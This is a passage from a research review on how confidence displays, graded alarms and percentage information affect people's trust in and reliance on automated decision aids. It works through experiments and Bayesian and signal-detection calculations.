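Averaged over all trials, the labels made no significant difference to anything Tatasciore and colleagues measured. Participants with labels accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for those without. Trust was also similar, at 2.57 with labels and 2.44 without, on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.30). *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no significant difference in trust between people with and without a confidence display.

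The two sets of results are compatible because half the labels were high and half were low. Participants agreed more readily when the label was high and less readily when it was low, so the shifts roughly cancelled out. The average criterion was −0.33 with labels and −0.31 without.

Labels could still have improved accuracy by making people cautious on the right trials, but only slightly. The average rates of acceptance and rejection imply about 84 correct decisions per 100 trials without labels and 85 with them. If d′ is about 1.9 and people use the best possible criterion, the signal detection model predicts about 86 without labels and 88 with them. An experiment of this size might easily miss such a small benefit.

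The trust questionnaire could not show whether trust differed between the two labels. Participants answered its six questions after each block, when they had seen 50 labels of each kind, so any rises and falls could have cancelled out. The questionnaire was sensitive enough to show higher trust after the block that showed the Recommender's calculations (2.60 against 2.41).

The workload ratings show why it matters how often participants are asked. Participants rated their workload after every mission, and these ratings differed between the two labels even though average workload did not differ between the two groups. A single workload question per block would have missed the effect. Trust may have followed the same pattern or may not have changed at all, so Tatasciore and colleagues demonstrated a shift in behaviour, not necessarily in trust.

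### Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice

In the vehicle task, even the somewhat confident advice was right more often than wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied an aid whose low-confidence advice was usually wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, where a neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and decide how to respond. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

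Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' description of the experiment, these pilots were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. However, many of them reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

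This habit was somewhat reasonable, because the aid was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence ones. If there are two possible responses, a pilot who always does the opposite of low-confidence advice will be right three times out of four. The same rule would fail in the vehicle task, where the opposite of somewhat confident advice was right only 40% of the time. The students in that task rejected about 37% of the somewhat confident advice.

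McGuirl and Sarter conclude that updated confidence information can improve trust calibration, partly because the pilots who had it estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. But an estimate of accuracy is a belief about the aid, and in Lee and See's sequence such beliefs come before trust and help shape it. The pilots' better estimates therefore do not show that their trust rose and fell with the confidence displayed.

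### How people treat each level of an alarm

People's responses differed more between the levels of a likelihood alarm than between the vehicle labels, especially when the alarm was the only evidence available. In the chemical plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, 88% of the alarms and 29% of the warnings were real. Participants who could not check the raw data acted on 99% of the alarms but only 31% of the warnings. Those who could check did so for 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and acted on the other 63% of alarms without checking. Sorkin and his co-authors had hoped for this division of effort, and it helped in the second task, where people with the likelihood alarm completed more chemical orders than people with the binary one.

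Wiczorek and colleagues then added a fourth level. Their 44 students had no way to check an alert, and responded like this on average:

| Alarm system | Level | Alerts that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
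| Four levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

(The remaining level in the three-level and four-level systems is a green light, which means that no alert is active.)

Some of these responses resemble probability matching, in which people act on an alarm about as often as it is right. According to *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), someone who knows an alarm is right 80% of the time will tend to acknowledge about four alerts in five. Matching is not the best policy. Wiczorek and Manzey deducted two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, so a participant who ignored every warning would have been right 71% of the time, compared with only 58% for one who acted on a random 31% of the warnings.

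With four levels, many people seemed to give up matching and in effect treat the levels as two, one for action and one for no action. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey classified how each participant responded to each level. Ten of the 14 participants with a four-level alarm ignored at least 90% of the lowest warnings, and half or more acted on at least 90% of the higher ones.

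If so, a binary alarm with its threshold in the middle of the four-level scale should work just as well. The study included one, and it worked better. Participants acted on almost every alert and missed fewer faults than with any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more. So part of the benefit of a graded signal may come from showing people the level at which to act. Having more than three levels can still help. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but no significant difference between four and five.

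Differences between the tasks may explain why graded alarms improved decisions when the vehicle labels did not. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants in the alarm studies had a second task, which left them less time to verify advice and gave them more reason to depend on the signal. Participants in the vehicle task could also work out the answer themselves, whereas those in the alarm studies without a checking option could rely only on the alert level.

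The two experiments with four-level alarms did not measure trust. Wiczorek and Manzey did measure it, and found that participants trusted the likelihood alarm more than the binary one. But participants rated the entire system, after a practice block and again after the main block. The gap already existed at the first rating, so the signals in the main block did not create it. Among participants who could check alerts, it had narrowed by the second rating. This is evidence that a graded display can raise overall trust, but not that trust rises with each alarm and falls with each warning.

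### Switching to the machine's answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied the question with a machine-learning aid. Their 72 online participants predicted whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. On each of 40 trials, they made their own prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the aid's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the aid was right about similar people. Some participants had to make this choice without seeing the aid's prediction.

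Zhang and colleagues measured trust mainly as the share of trials on which participants chose the aid's prediction. For participants who could see the prediction, this included only trials where they disagreed with it. Without confidence scores, the share was about the same whether the aid's confidence was high or low. When scores were shown, participants switched to the aid's prediction clearly more often if its confidence was above 80%. There was little difference between 50% and 80%, and below 60% participants seemed to switch slightly less than they would have without a score. The pattern was similar among participants who had to decide whether to use the aid's prediction without seeing it.

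Accuracy did not improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the aid was right 75% of the time. Cases that were hard for the aid were usually hard for participants too, so their own answers were poor substitutes when the aid's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, participants rarely disagreed with it anyway.

Zhang and colleagues preferred a behavioural measure because earlier work suggested that people's reported trust may not match what they do. That is sensible for a designer who cares about decisions, but it raises the same problem as calling compliance a form of trust. Someone who is right 65% of the time, and reads that the aid is right nine times in ten on similar cases, has good reason to switch to its answer whatever her attitude to the aid. The distinction between trust and behaviour is easy to lose in summaries. *Does Calibration Affect Human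 Actions?* (2025), for example, cites the experiment as showing that confidence scores help to calibrate trust, alongside a later study in which the scores barely affected trust.

### What a supervisor with unchanging trust would do

A supervisor whose trust in the Recommender never changes should still treat the two labels differently if she believes them. If p is the chance that the advice is right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the criterion that produces the most correct decisions:

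Best c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For somewhat confident advice, p is 0.6 and d′ is 1.87, so the best criterion is −0.22. The students averaged −0.23, almost exactly right. For highly confident advice, p is 0.9 and d′ is 1.80, so the best criterion is −1.22, but the students averaged only −0.53. They shifted their criterion in the right direction, but by less than a third of the ideal distance.

The labels alone therefore justify a larger shift than the one that occurred, so a rise in trust isn't needed to explain it. A change in trust also isn't needed to explain why pilots reject advice that is usually wrong, or why participants act on nearly every alarm when 88% of alarms are real. Matching is a less sensible strategy, but it still follows the odds.

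This does not rule out a change in trust. The odds might influence a supervisor through trust, if "highly confident" makes her feel surer of the aid and that feeling makes her agree. The small shift could also mean that the students only partly trusted the labels. We cannot tell from behaviour which explanation is right. Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that researchers have had trouble showing that an alarm's reliability affects people's responses through trust.

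### Judgements made before the result

A more direct test would ask people about the aid after they have seen the signal but before they know the result. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) comes close to this. In its online experiment, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an aid's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They had to say whether the aid was correct or wrong, and found out immediately afterwards. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants decide. They completed 50 trials and earned one cent for each right answer.

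The aid was correct half the time in every condition, but the relationship between its confidence scores and its accuracy varied by group. In the standard condition, it was nearly always right when its score was above 50% and nearly always wrong when its score was below 50%. Other groups saw scores that were too high or too low, and one group saw reversed scores, where high confidence meant that the aid was probably wrong.

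Li and Steyvers modelled the judgements with an equation that converts the stated confidence, c, into the accuracy that the participant expects, v:

ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[c/(1 − c)]

The intercept b is baseline trust, the tendency to believe the aid whatever confidence it states. The slope w is sensitivity to stated confidence. At the start, the estimated averages were 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. With these values, a participant expects the aid to be right 89% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 71% of the time when it states 60%. So before they had much experience with the aid, participants already expected it to be right more often when it stated higher confidence.

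Participants also learned what the score meant. By trial 50, the slope had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three conditions where higher scores meant higher accuracy. In the reversed condition, it fell to −1.2, and average accuracy rose from 42% in the first ten trials to 69% in the last ten. But 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, and their average slope ended near zero. They had stopped using the score as a sign of accuracy but hadn't learned that it was reversed.

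This is good evidence that a signal changes what people expect before they see the result. However, it concerns one prediction at a time, and participants could only answer "correct" or "wrong". The model also assumes the distinction that matters here, that a high score raises v on that trial but the baseline, b, can change only after feedback. The model matched 75% of the judgements, so holding b fixed between signal and result is a workable assumption, but Li and Steyvers did not compare it with a model in which the signal changes b directly.

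Other recent experiments have asked for ratings on a scale. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty and had participants rate their confidence in its response on every question. The paper speculates that participants based this rating on the uncertainty information. If so, the rating may reflect little more than what the display showed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when an AI system's certainty was high. This is self-confidence rather than trust in the system, and it can rise because the person and the system agree.

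Other studies measured trust too late in each trial to isolate the effect of the aid's stated confidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) asked two trust questions on every trial, but only after participants had seen the correct answer. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* collected ratings only at the end of each of its 100 trials.

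The closest evidence of a direct effect on trust in the aid itself comes from people in the role of pedestrians, not supervisors. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), participants trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it displayed high confidence than low confidence (p = 0.003). This comparison does not show whether their trust changed when they read the number or later in the encounter. In interviews, four participants said that only a high figure would increase their trust, while 12 said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, which one of them took as a sign of honesty. A low figure might therefore make some people less confident in what the vehicle is about to do but still improve their opinion of the vehicle. There is much stronger evidence that confidence signals change expectations about a single output than that they change trust in the aid.

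## Does a graded signal soften the loss of trust after a mistake?

A graded signal may soften the loss of trust after a false alarm, but the direct evidence is limited and comes mainly from one experiment with simulated drones. Supervisors might lose less trust after a wrong recommendation if the aid had marked it as doubtful. But a graded signal also marks some wrong recommendations as confident, and those may reduce trust more than an error with no label. The average loss could therefore shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on how supervisors react to each kind of error and how many of each they see.

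### The drone experiment with two alarms

The most direct test is the 2017 drone study by Yang and colleagues, which also supplied the data for Guo and Yang's Beta model. Participants steered the drones and looked for threats using a detector that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials. Some participants had a binary alarm and others a likelihood alarm.

In Guo and Yang's procedure, participants practised steering for 30 trials and then did both tasks together for eight more, which included examples of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. They then completed the 100 main trials, with a five-minute break halfway. After every trial, they rated how reliable they thought the drones were, how much they trusted them, and how confident they felt. Because participants rated trust and perceived reliability separately, researchers can check whether a false alarm lowers trust only to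 the extent that it lowers the supervisor's estimate of the detector's accuracy.

In June 2016, while the experiment was still running, Robohub reported that Yang and Shah expected the likelihood alarm to ease the cry wolf effect, so they had this explanation before they had the full results. In the abstract of the finished paper, they write only that more transparency "may mitigate" the effect. The abstract gives no significance test and no figures for the loss of trust after a false alarm with either type of alarm. A stronger claim would need a significance test and the average trust adjustment after each of the four outcomes for each type of alarm, with false warnings reported separately from false dangers.

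An experiment of this size could miss a fairly large effect. In the picture-recognition task by Yang and colleagues, a mistake lowered trust by about 4.3 points out of 100, and the standard deviation of the participants' averages was about 4.4. In the drone study, 39 people had binary alarms. With another 39 using likelihood alarms and the same spread, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be 4.4 × √(2/39), or 1.0 points. The likelihood alarm would then have to reduce the loss by about 2 points, nearly half, for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. A comparison within one reliability level, with 13 people per alarm, would need a reduction of about 3.6 points. These figures are probably a little high, because participants saw more mistakes in the drone task than in the picture-recognition task, so each person's average would vary less by chance.

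An effect too small to detect on one trial could still matter over a session. The less reliable detector in the experiment by Du and colleagues produced 11 false alarms in 50 trials, a rate that would give 22 in a 100-trial session. If each false alarm lowered trust by one point less with a graded signal than with a binary alarm, the supervisor's trust could be up to 22 points higher by the end of the session. The real difference would be smaller, since trust tends to change less as supervisors gain experience.

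Du and colleagues cite the 2017 study and two others for the finding that people trust and depend on higher-likelihood alerts more than lower-likelihood ones. This finding is about differences between alert levels, not the loss of trust after a mistake. The summary is also loose, because Wiczorek and Manzey, who ran one of the three studies, collected trust ratings only for the whole alarm system.

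### What a supervisor can learn from one error

An invented example shows why the label on an error should matter. Suppose an aid marks each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", like the Recommender in the vehicle task. The supervisor thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either the labels are informative, and the aid is right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident, or the labels mean nothing, and it is right 75% of the time with either one.

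Now the aid makes an error. By Bayes' rule, her new belief that the labels are honest is the chance of that error under honest labels, divided by the sum of its chances under both possibilities:

- error marked "somewhat confident": 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.62
- error marked "highly confident": 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.29

When the automation makes an error after signaling low confidence, the error is evidence that its confidence labels are accurate, because accurate labels would lead the supervisor to expect more errors at low confidence. An error after it signals high confidence is evidence against their accuracy.

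So far the aid is right 75% of the time overall under either possibility (if it uses the labels equally often), so an error can't change her opinion of the aid itself. To allow for that, suppose she is also unsure whether the aid is good or poor, again at even odds. At each label, a good aid is right five percentage points more often than the figures above, and a poor aid five points less often. Her two beliefs start at 0.50 and change as follows after a single trial:

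| Label | Result | Belief that the labels are honest | Belief that the aid is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | – | 0.40 |
| Somewhat confident | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Highly confident | Wrong | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| None | Right | – | 0.53 |
| Somewhat confident | Right | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Highly confident | Right | 0.55 | 0.53 |

When an aid makes an error on a judgment it had marked as doubtful, a supervisor can come to trust the confidence labels more and the aid less. If an experiment measures trust on a single scale, her rating may reflect either change, or a mixture of the two that looks like no change.

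After an error with the lower label, the supervisor's belief in the aid is 0.42, slightly higher than the 0.40 without labels, but after an error with the higher label it is only 0.36. If the labels are honest, 80% of errors carry the lower label, and the average belief after an error is 0.41, barely better than without labels. For a supervisor who was certain from the start that the labels were honest, the average would be exactly 0.40, so the labels would not soften the loss overall. The same holds for any calibrated signal that a supervisor fully understands. She can blame the aid less for some errors and more for others, but its errors as a whole remain just as strong evidence that the aid is poor.

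People may react to surprise instead of weighing evidence this carefully. In a simple rule of this kind, the change in trust after an alert is

k × (result − expected chance)

where the result is 1 if the alert was real and 0 if it was false, and k is a positive constant. Take the invented drone alarm from the start, where 54% of binary alerts were real, compared with 88% of the dangers and 38% of the warnings. A false binary alert costs 0.54k. A false "danger" costs 0.88k and a false "warning" only 0.38k, and ten of the 11 false alerts were warnings. The average false alert therefore costs 0.42k, or 22% less than with the binary alarm.

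Under this rule, real alerts also raise trust by 22% less on average, because the supervisor fully expects most of the real dangers. Her trust rises and falls less but ends up at the same level. Researchers who looked only at false alarms would see a smaller loss of trust, but they would also need to measure the gains after real alerts to know whether she ended up with more trust overall.

### Confident errors

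A graded signal can soften the loss of trust only if the aid tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. If an overconfident aid puts the higher label on 80% of its errors, the average belief in the aid after an error falls to 0.37 for the supervisor in the example, which is lower than with no labels.

Her belief in the labels also recovers slowly. An error labeled "highly confident" divides the odds that the labels are honest by 2.5, while a correct recommendation with that label multiplies them by only 1.2. She therefore needs about five correct "highly confident" recommendations to make up for one such error, and about 15 to make up for three. Correct recommendations with the lower label slightly reduce the odds.

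Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a game where participants' bets on an AI system's answers were used to track their trust. A few errors with inaccurate confidence damaged trust, which recovered very slowly. Correct answers with low confidence also did harm, though of a different kind. Both effects fit the example, where a confident error and a correct but low-confidence recommendation each lower belief in the labels.

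However, a smaller bet can have more than one cause. Someone who no longer believes the displayed confidence has lost a way of telling good answers from bad ones, so she should bet less even if her opinion of the system's overall accuracy hasn't changed. The slow recovery may therefore reflect lost trust in the signal rather than in the aid. Many of Li and Steyvers' participants likewise stopped using the reversed scores.

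An experiment with robots gives even clearer evidence that confidence feedback affects behaviour. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) had people share control with a robot whose reliability dropped at certain points, and asked them during the run how much they trusted it. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. This counts against the idea that a confidence display helps mainly by protecting trust when an aid fails. People seem to have used the display to decide when to take over, which they can do whether or not they trust the robot.

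In Kim and colleagues' experiment, pharmacists' trust fell sharply after errors despite the confidence cue. We can't tell whether it would have fallen further without the cue, because the published averages combine errors the system made with high confidence and errors it made with low confidence.

### Explaining an aid's limits in advance

A graded signal prepares the supervisor for a possible error just before it happens. Designers can also explain an aid's weaknesses before she first uses it. If errors reduce trust less when she expects them, this explanation should also soften the loss of trust, and some evidence from driving simulators suggests that it does.

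In one simulator experiment, 31 people rode along a motorway in a car that steered and overtook by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them and made a safe stop. All 31 had already experienced a malfunction in practice, but nobody had explained its cause. A second experiment with 47 people compared two kinds of preparation. Some participants knew only that the car would switch to a safe mode if something failed. The others learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they also went through a malfunction in practice. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. The ratings of those whose car malfunctioned in the main drive were:

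| Preparation | People | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice malfunction, no explanation | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice malfunction and explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped significantly and then recovered in the two groups that received no explanation, but it hardly changed in the group that received one. The explanation itself does not seem to have lowered trust, since people who received it did not trust the car significantly less before the main drive (5.19 against 5.33).

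The second experiment on its own can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice malfunction, because the same people had both. Participants in the first experiment had the practice malfunction without the explanation, and their trust still fell by 0.63 points, so practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a drop. But these comparisons involve very small groups, and some are across two experiments with different procedures. A significant drop among 11 people and a non-significant one among 12 also don't establish that the drops differ in size.

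The first experiment included something closer to a low-confidence signal. When the car approached a situation it couldn't handle, it issued a request for the driver to take over. Average trust across all 31 drivers fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request, even though nothing had gone wrong, and returned to 5.52 after the next manoeuvre. Trust fell again after a later request and had not risen by the last rating. So an aid can lose some trust by signalling its limits, although less than the 0.63 points lost after a malfunction. The drivers also had to put down their game and drive, which may have annoyed them.

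Evidence from decision aids is mixed. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 pictures with an aid. Those who then learned how many errors the aid had made rated it more favourably than those who did not, which suggests that people may imagine a worse record than the real one. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people adapt to unreliable aids, reviews an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which statements made beforehand raised or lowered people's expectations of an aid that was right 75% of the time. The statements did not affect compliance or reliance over the following days. In Schuler's own experiments, participants told in advance about the chance of errors adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who were not.

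Telling supervisors the odds in advance probably can't remove blame altogether. Yang and colleagues explain that in research on outcome bias, people judge a decision more harshly after a bad result even when experimenters have stated the exact chances of each outcome, so that people learn nothing new about the odds from the result. A supervisor who has read "60%" may likewise blame the aid for a wrong answer.

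Yang and colleagues also discuss hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand. After a false "danger", the supervisor may feel that the empty photographs were predictable, which would make the confident alert seem a worse mistake. After a false "warning", the supervisor may feel that the alert was clearly doubtful and that its lower confidence level was appropriate. Hindsight would then make the two errors seem more different than the odds justify. But Yang and colleagues did not test hindsight bias, so this is a guess.

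### Other reasons why a false "warning" might cost less trust

Even a clear difference between the alarms in the drone study would not show why it arose. For example, supervisors may not see a false "warning" as a mistake, as Wiczorek and Manzey expected. If so, the graded signal reduces the number of events that supervisors regard as mistakes, rather than softening the loss of trust after each one.

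Ratings of perceived reliability could show whether supervisors count false warnings as correct outputs. The detector in the invented example is right on 37 of 50 trials, or 74%. A supervisor who counts its ten false warnings as correct would rate its reliability at 47 out of 50, or 94%. The 2017 participants rated reliability after every trial, so a gap of this size should be visible in their ratings. But they had seen an example of a false alarm during practice, which may have encouraged them to count an alert on an empty photograph as an error, whatever the alert said.

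Checking offers another explanation, because supervisors are more likely to check a "warning" and harmless mistakes reduce trust less. But this effect is limited. In the memory task by Yang and colleagues, trust fell by 5.0 points when a mistake led to a wrong answer and by 3.7 when the participant avoided one. Even if likelihood alarms turned every harmful false alert into a harmless one, they would reduce the loss by only 1.3 points, or about a quarter. More realistically, if people checked 60% of binary alerts and 90% of warnings, the reduction would be 0.4 points. Checking alone could hardly produce a difference large enough to detect in a group of 39.

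Checking matters more for the other half of the cry wolf effect, the neglect of alarms. Schuler reviews four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of the alarms were real. When few alarms were real, participants ignored many of them if they couldn't check them, but far fewer if they could, even when checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when a second task became more demanding. The alarms were ordinary binary ones throughout, so neglect depends a great deal on whether people have the means and time to check. A likelihood alarm could therefore reduce neglect just by helping a busy supervisor choose which alerts to check, even if her trust stayed the same.

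A false "warning" may also be less noticeable than a false "danger", since an amber light or a milder word might be easier to forget than a red light and a spoken "Danger". A study using a simulated collision-avoidance task gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. When false alarms and misses were equally noticeable, the 68 participants lost similar amounts of trust whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter could give "warning" and "danger" the same colour, volume and length, and swap the words for half of the participants.

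Different starting levels of trust are less of a worry. Trust in a likelihood alarm may start higher, as it did for Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, but in Guo and Yang's model a failure lowers high trust by more. With 100 units of experience and a failure weight of 50, one failure lowers trust by 27 points from a start of 0.80, but by only 20 points from 0.60. A higher start should therefore make the loss after a false alarm look larger, so it can't explain a smaller loss unless the supervisor's early liking for the display also makes her trust more stable.

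These explanations lead to different predictions if researchers separate the alerts by level. The table compares each event with the same event under a binary alarm.

| Explanation | False "warning" | False "danger" | Real "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors react to surprise | Smaller loss | Larger loss | Larger gain |
| A false "warning" isn't a mistake | Little or no loss | Same loss | Same or smaller gain |
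| Supervisors check warnings and avoid harm | Same loss if the outcome is the same | Same loss if the outcome is the same | Same gain if the outcome is the same |
| A "warning" is less noticeable | Smaller loss | Same loss | Smaller gain |

Every explanation except the checking one predicts that a false "warning" will reduce trust less than a false binary alarm, so that finding alone does little to distinguish among them. False dangers and real warnings are more informative, but a good likelihood alarm produces very few false dangers. The invented alarm would give each supervisor two in 100 trials, and a group of 39 people only 78, some of them late in the session when trust has settled. To study confident errors, an experimenter has to add more of them, which makes the signal less calibrated and gives participants good reason to stop believing it.

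None of these mechanisms does much to soften the loss of trust after a miss. A three-level alarm stays silent both when the evidence is just below the threshold and when there is none, so a miss comes with no sign of uncertainty. Designers could grade the silence too, for example as "probably clear" or "clear", but supervisors would then have another reason to check when nothing is wrong. People may be more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that supervisors checked more as either alarms or silences became less accurate. The increase was steeper for silences, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

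## Why do some confidence displays leave overall trust unchanged?

Several experiments have found no significant difference in overall trust between people who saw a confidence display and people who saw none, or between people who saw different displays. People may have ignored the display, or it may have shown them nothing they couldn't already see. Trust may also have risen after some signals and fallen after others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Trust could still have changed from moment to moment in some of these cases, and few of the experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

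### A percentage with a narrow range

In the second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship that was often on course to hit another. An aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to act. A score then showed how safe and efficient the manoeuvre was and how well it followed the rules for avoiding collisions. Beside each recommendation, half of the students also saw the aid's confidence, as a percentage, that this was the best manoeuvre.

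The percentages made little difference. Students who saw them followed 75.3% of the recommended turns, and the others followed 72.2%. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if the display had no effect as if it had one, which is modest support for no effect. At the end of the session, average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.24 with the percentages and 8.10 without (p = 0.23).

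The result for trust is less conclusive than it looks. The reported test is consistent with two groups of 21, although 56 students took part. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about half a point to a loss of about 2.3 points. The percentages probably didn't raise trust by much, but they could have lowered it considerably. Because students rated their trust only once, the experiment can't show whether trust rose and fell with the percentages.

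The display's narrow range may explain the weak response. The aid recommended 32 turns, as follows:

| Confidence shown | Recommended turns | Correct | Followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 7 (58%) | 64% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 8 (73%) | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 9 (100%) | 81% |

The aid's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, but the confidence it displayed ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who took the displayed figures at face value would expect even the best recommendations to be wrong at least one time in five, but they were never wrong. Experience was unlikely to correct this impression, because an aid that was right 77.5% of the time would still get all nine of those recommendations right about one time in ten.

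Students did follow the aid less when its confidence was lower, but the percentages may not have been the reason. The figures in the last column combine students who saw the percentages with students who didn't. The researchers gave the aid lower confidence on harder problems, where turning left and turning right were almost equally safe. Students without the percentages could see the same ships and may have sensed which problems were hard. In that case, the percentages mostly repeated information already on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning their vehicle labels to missions at random.

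The researchers suggest that students learned from their scores that the aid failed more often on hard problems, trusted it less on those problems, and therefore followed it less. This would be a momentary change in trust, but the researchers infer it only from compliance.

Other kinds of transparency may have had an effect in the same task. In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students that the aid took the collision rules into account. These students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the rules. In an earlier study, where the aid ignored the rules, participants followed 48%. So compliance can differ measurably in this task, although the two figures come from separate studies.

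### Predictive values and hit rates

Du and colleagues compared three kinds of percentage with each other rather than with no percentage. All three described the accuracy of the same drone detectors, but some were easier to use than others.

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off the alarm. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real. People often confuse the two, and Du and colleagues give an example from airport security in which they are very different. A detector sounds for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't, and only 1% of bags contain one. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and 95 of these set off the alarm. But so do 5% of the 9,900 safe bags, which is another 495. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

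95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

When this detector is silent, on the other hand, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

A supervisor who knows only the hit rate can't tell how likely it is that a bag that sets off the alarm contains a threat. She also needs to know how often the detector sounds for safe bags and how common threats are, and has to combine these figures using Bayes' rule. A predictive value gives her that probability directly, and a calibrated graded signal gives a separate predictive value for each level.

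In the drone task, 30% of trials included a threat, but the researchers did not tell participants this. One group saw the detector's overall success rate, another saw its predictive values for alerts and for silence, and the third saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of threat-free trials on which it stays silent). The averages for the less reliable detector were:

| Information shown | Figures | Trust (0 to 100) | Alerts accepted unchecked | Silences left unchecked |
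|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 53 | 32% | 47% |
| Predictive values | 54% and 92% | 53 | 18% | 84% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 59 | 33% | 38% |

The first two groups gave the same average trust rating, yet one left the silent detector unchecked almost twice as often. This may be because an overall success rate of 74% could lead a supervisor to think that about a quarter of silences are wrong, whereas the predictive value shows that only 8% are. She can use this information without forming a better opinion of the detector. The pattern was similar for the more reliable detector, where the three groups left 80%, 91% and 60% of silences unchecked.

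The differences in trust and acceptance of alerts were not significant. Participants in every group checked more alerts than they needed to, and some said this was because the flying task was boring. Preferences like this can affect compliance without changing trust.

However, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference in trust. Each group had about 20 people, and with the reported standard errors, two groups would have to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Everyone also saw some kind of percentage, so the experiment can't show whether percentages raise trust compared with no information. The percentages were fixed, so people couldn't use them to tell which alerts to doubt.

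Du and colleagues suggest that trust depended mainly on the detector's actual performance, which was the same for all three groups. Participants found out after every trial whether they had identified the threat correctly, so they had plenty of evidence about the detector besides the percentage. Their trust ratings reflected this evidence, averaging about 55 for the less reliable detector and 73 for the more reliable one.

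Du and colleagues' direct comparison did not confirm that the type of number affects trust, although earlier, separate experiments with different tasks had hinted that it could. According to their review, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that people trusted a combat identification aid more when they knew its predictive value. Bagheri and Jamieson found no evidence of a benefit from telling people what was in effect a hit rate.

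### A precise number that people may have ignored

Unlike those fixed percentages, the signal in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) changed on every trial, but it made no measurable difference to how well people performed. The study did not measure trust, but its results are relevant because a signal that people ignore can hardly change their trust.

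Participants judged whether a pattern of coloured dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, for example "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not what each number stood for. After every trial, they learned whether their answer was correct.

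The aid improved participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with the number, and by 0.55 in the one without it. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that participants seem to have ignored the number entirely, perhaps to save effort.

This was a waste of good information. If the two colours are equally common, an evidence strength of s means that the aid's chance of being right is

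1 / (1 + e^(−3s))

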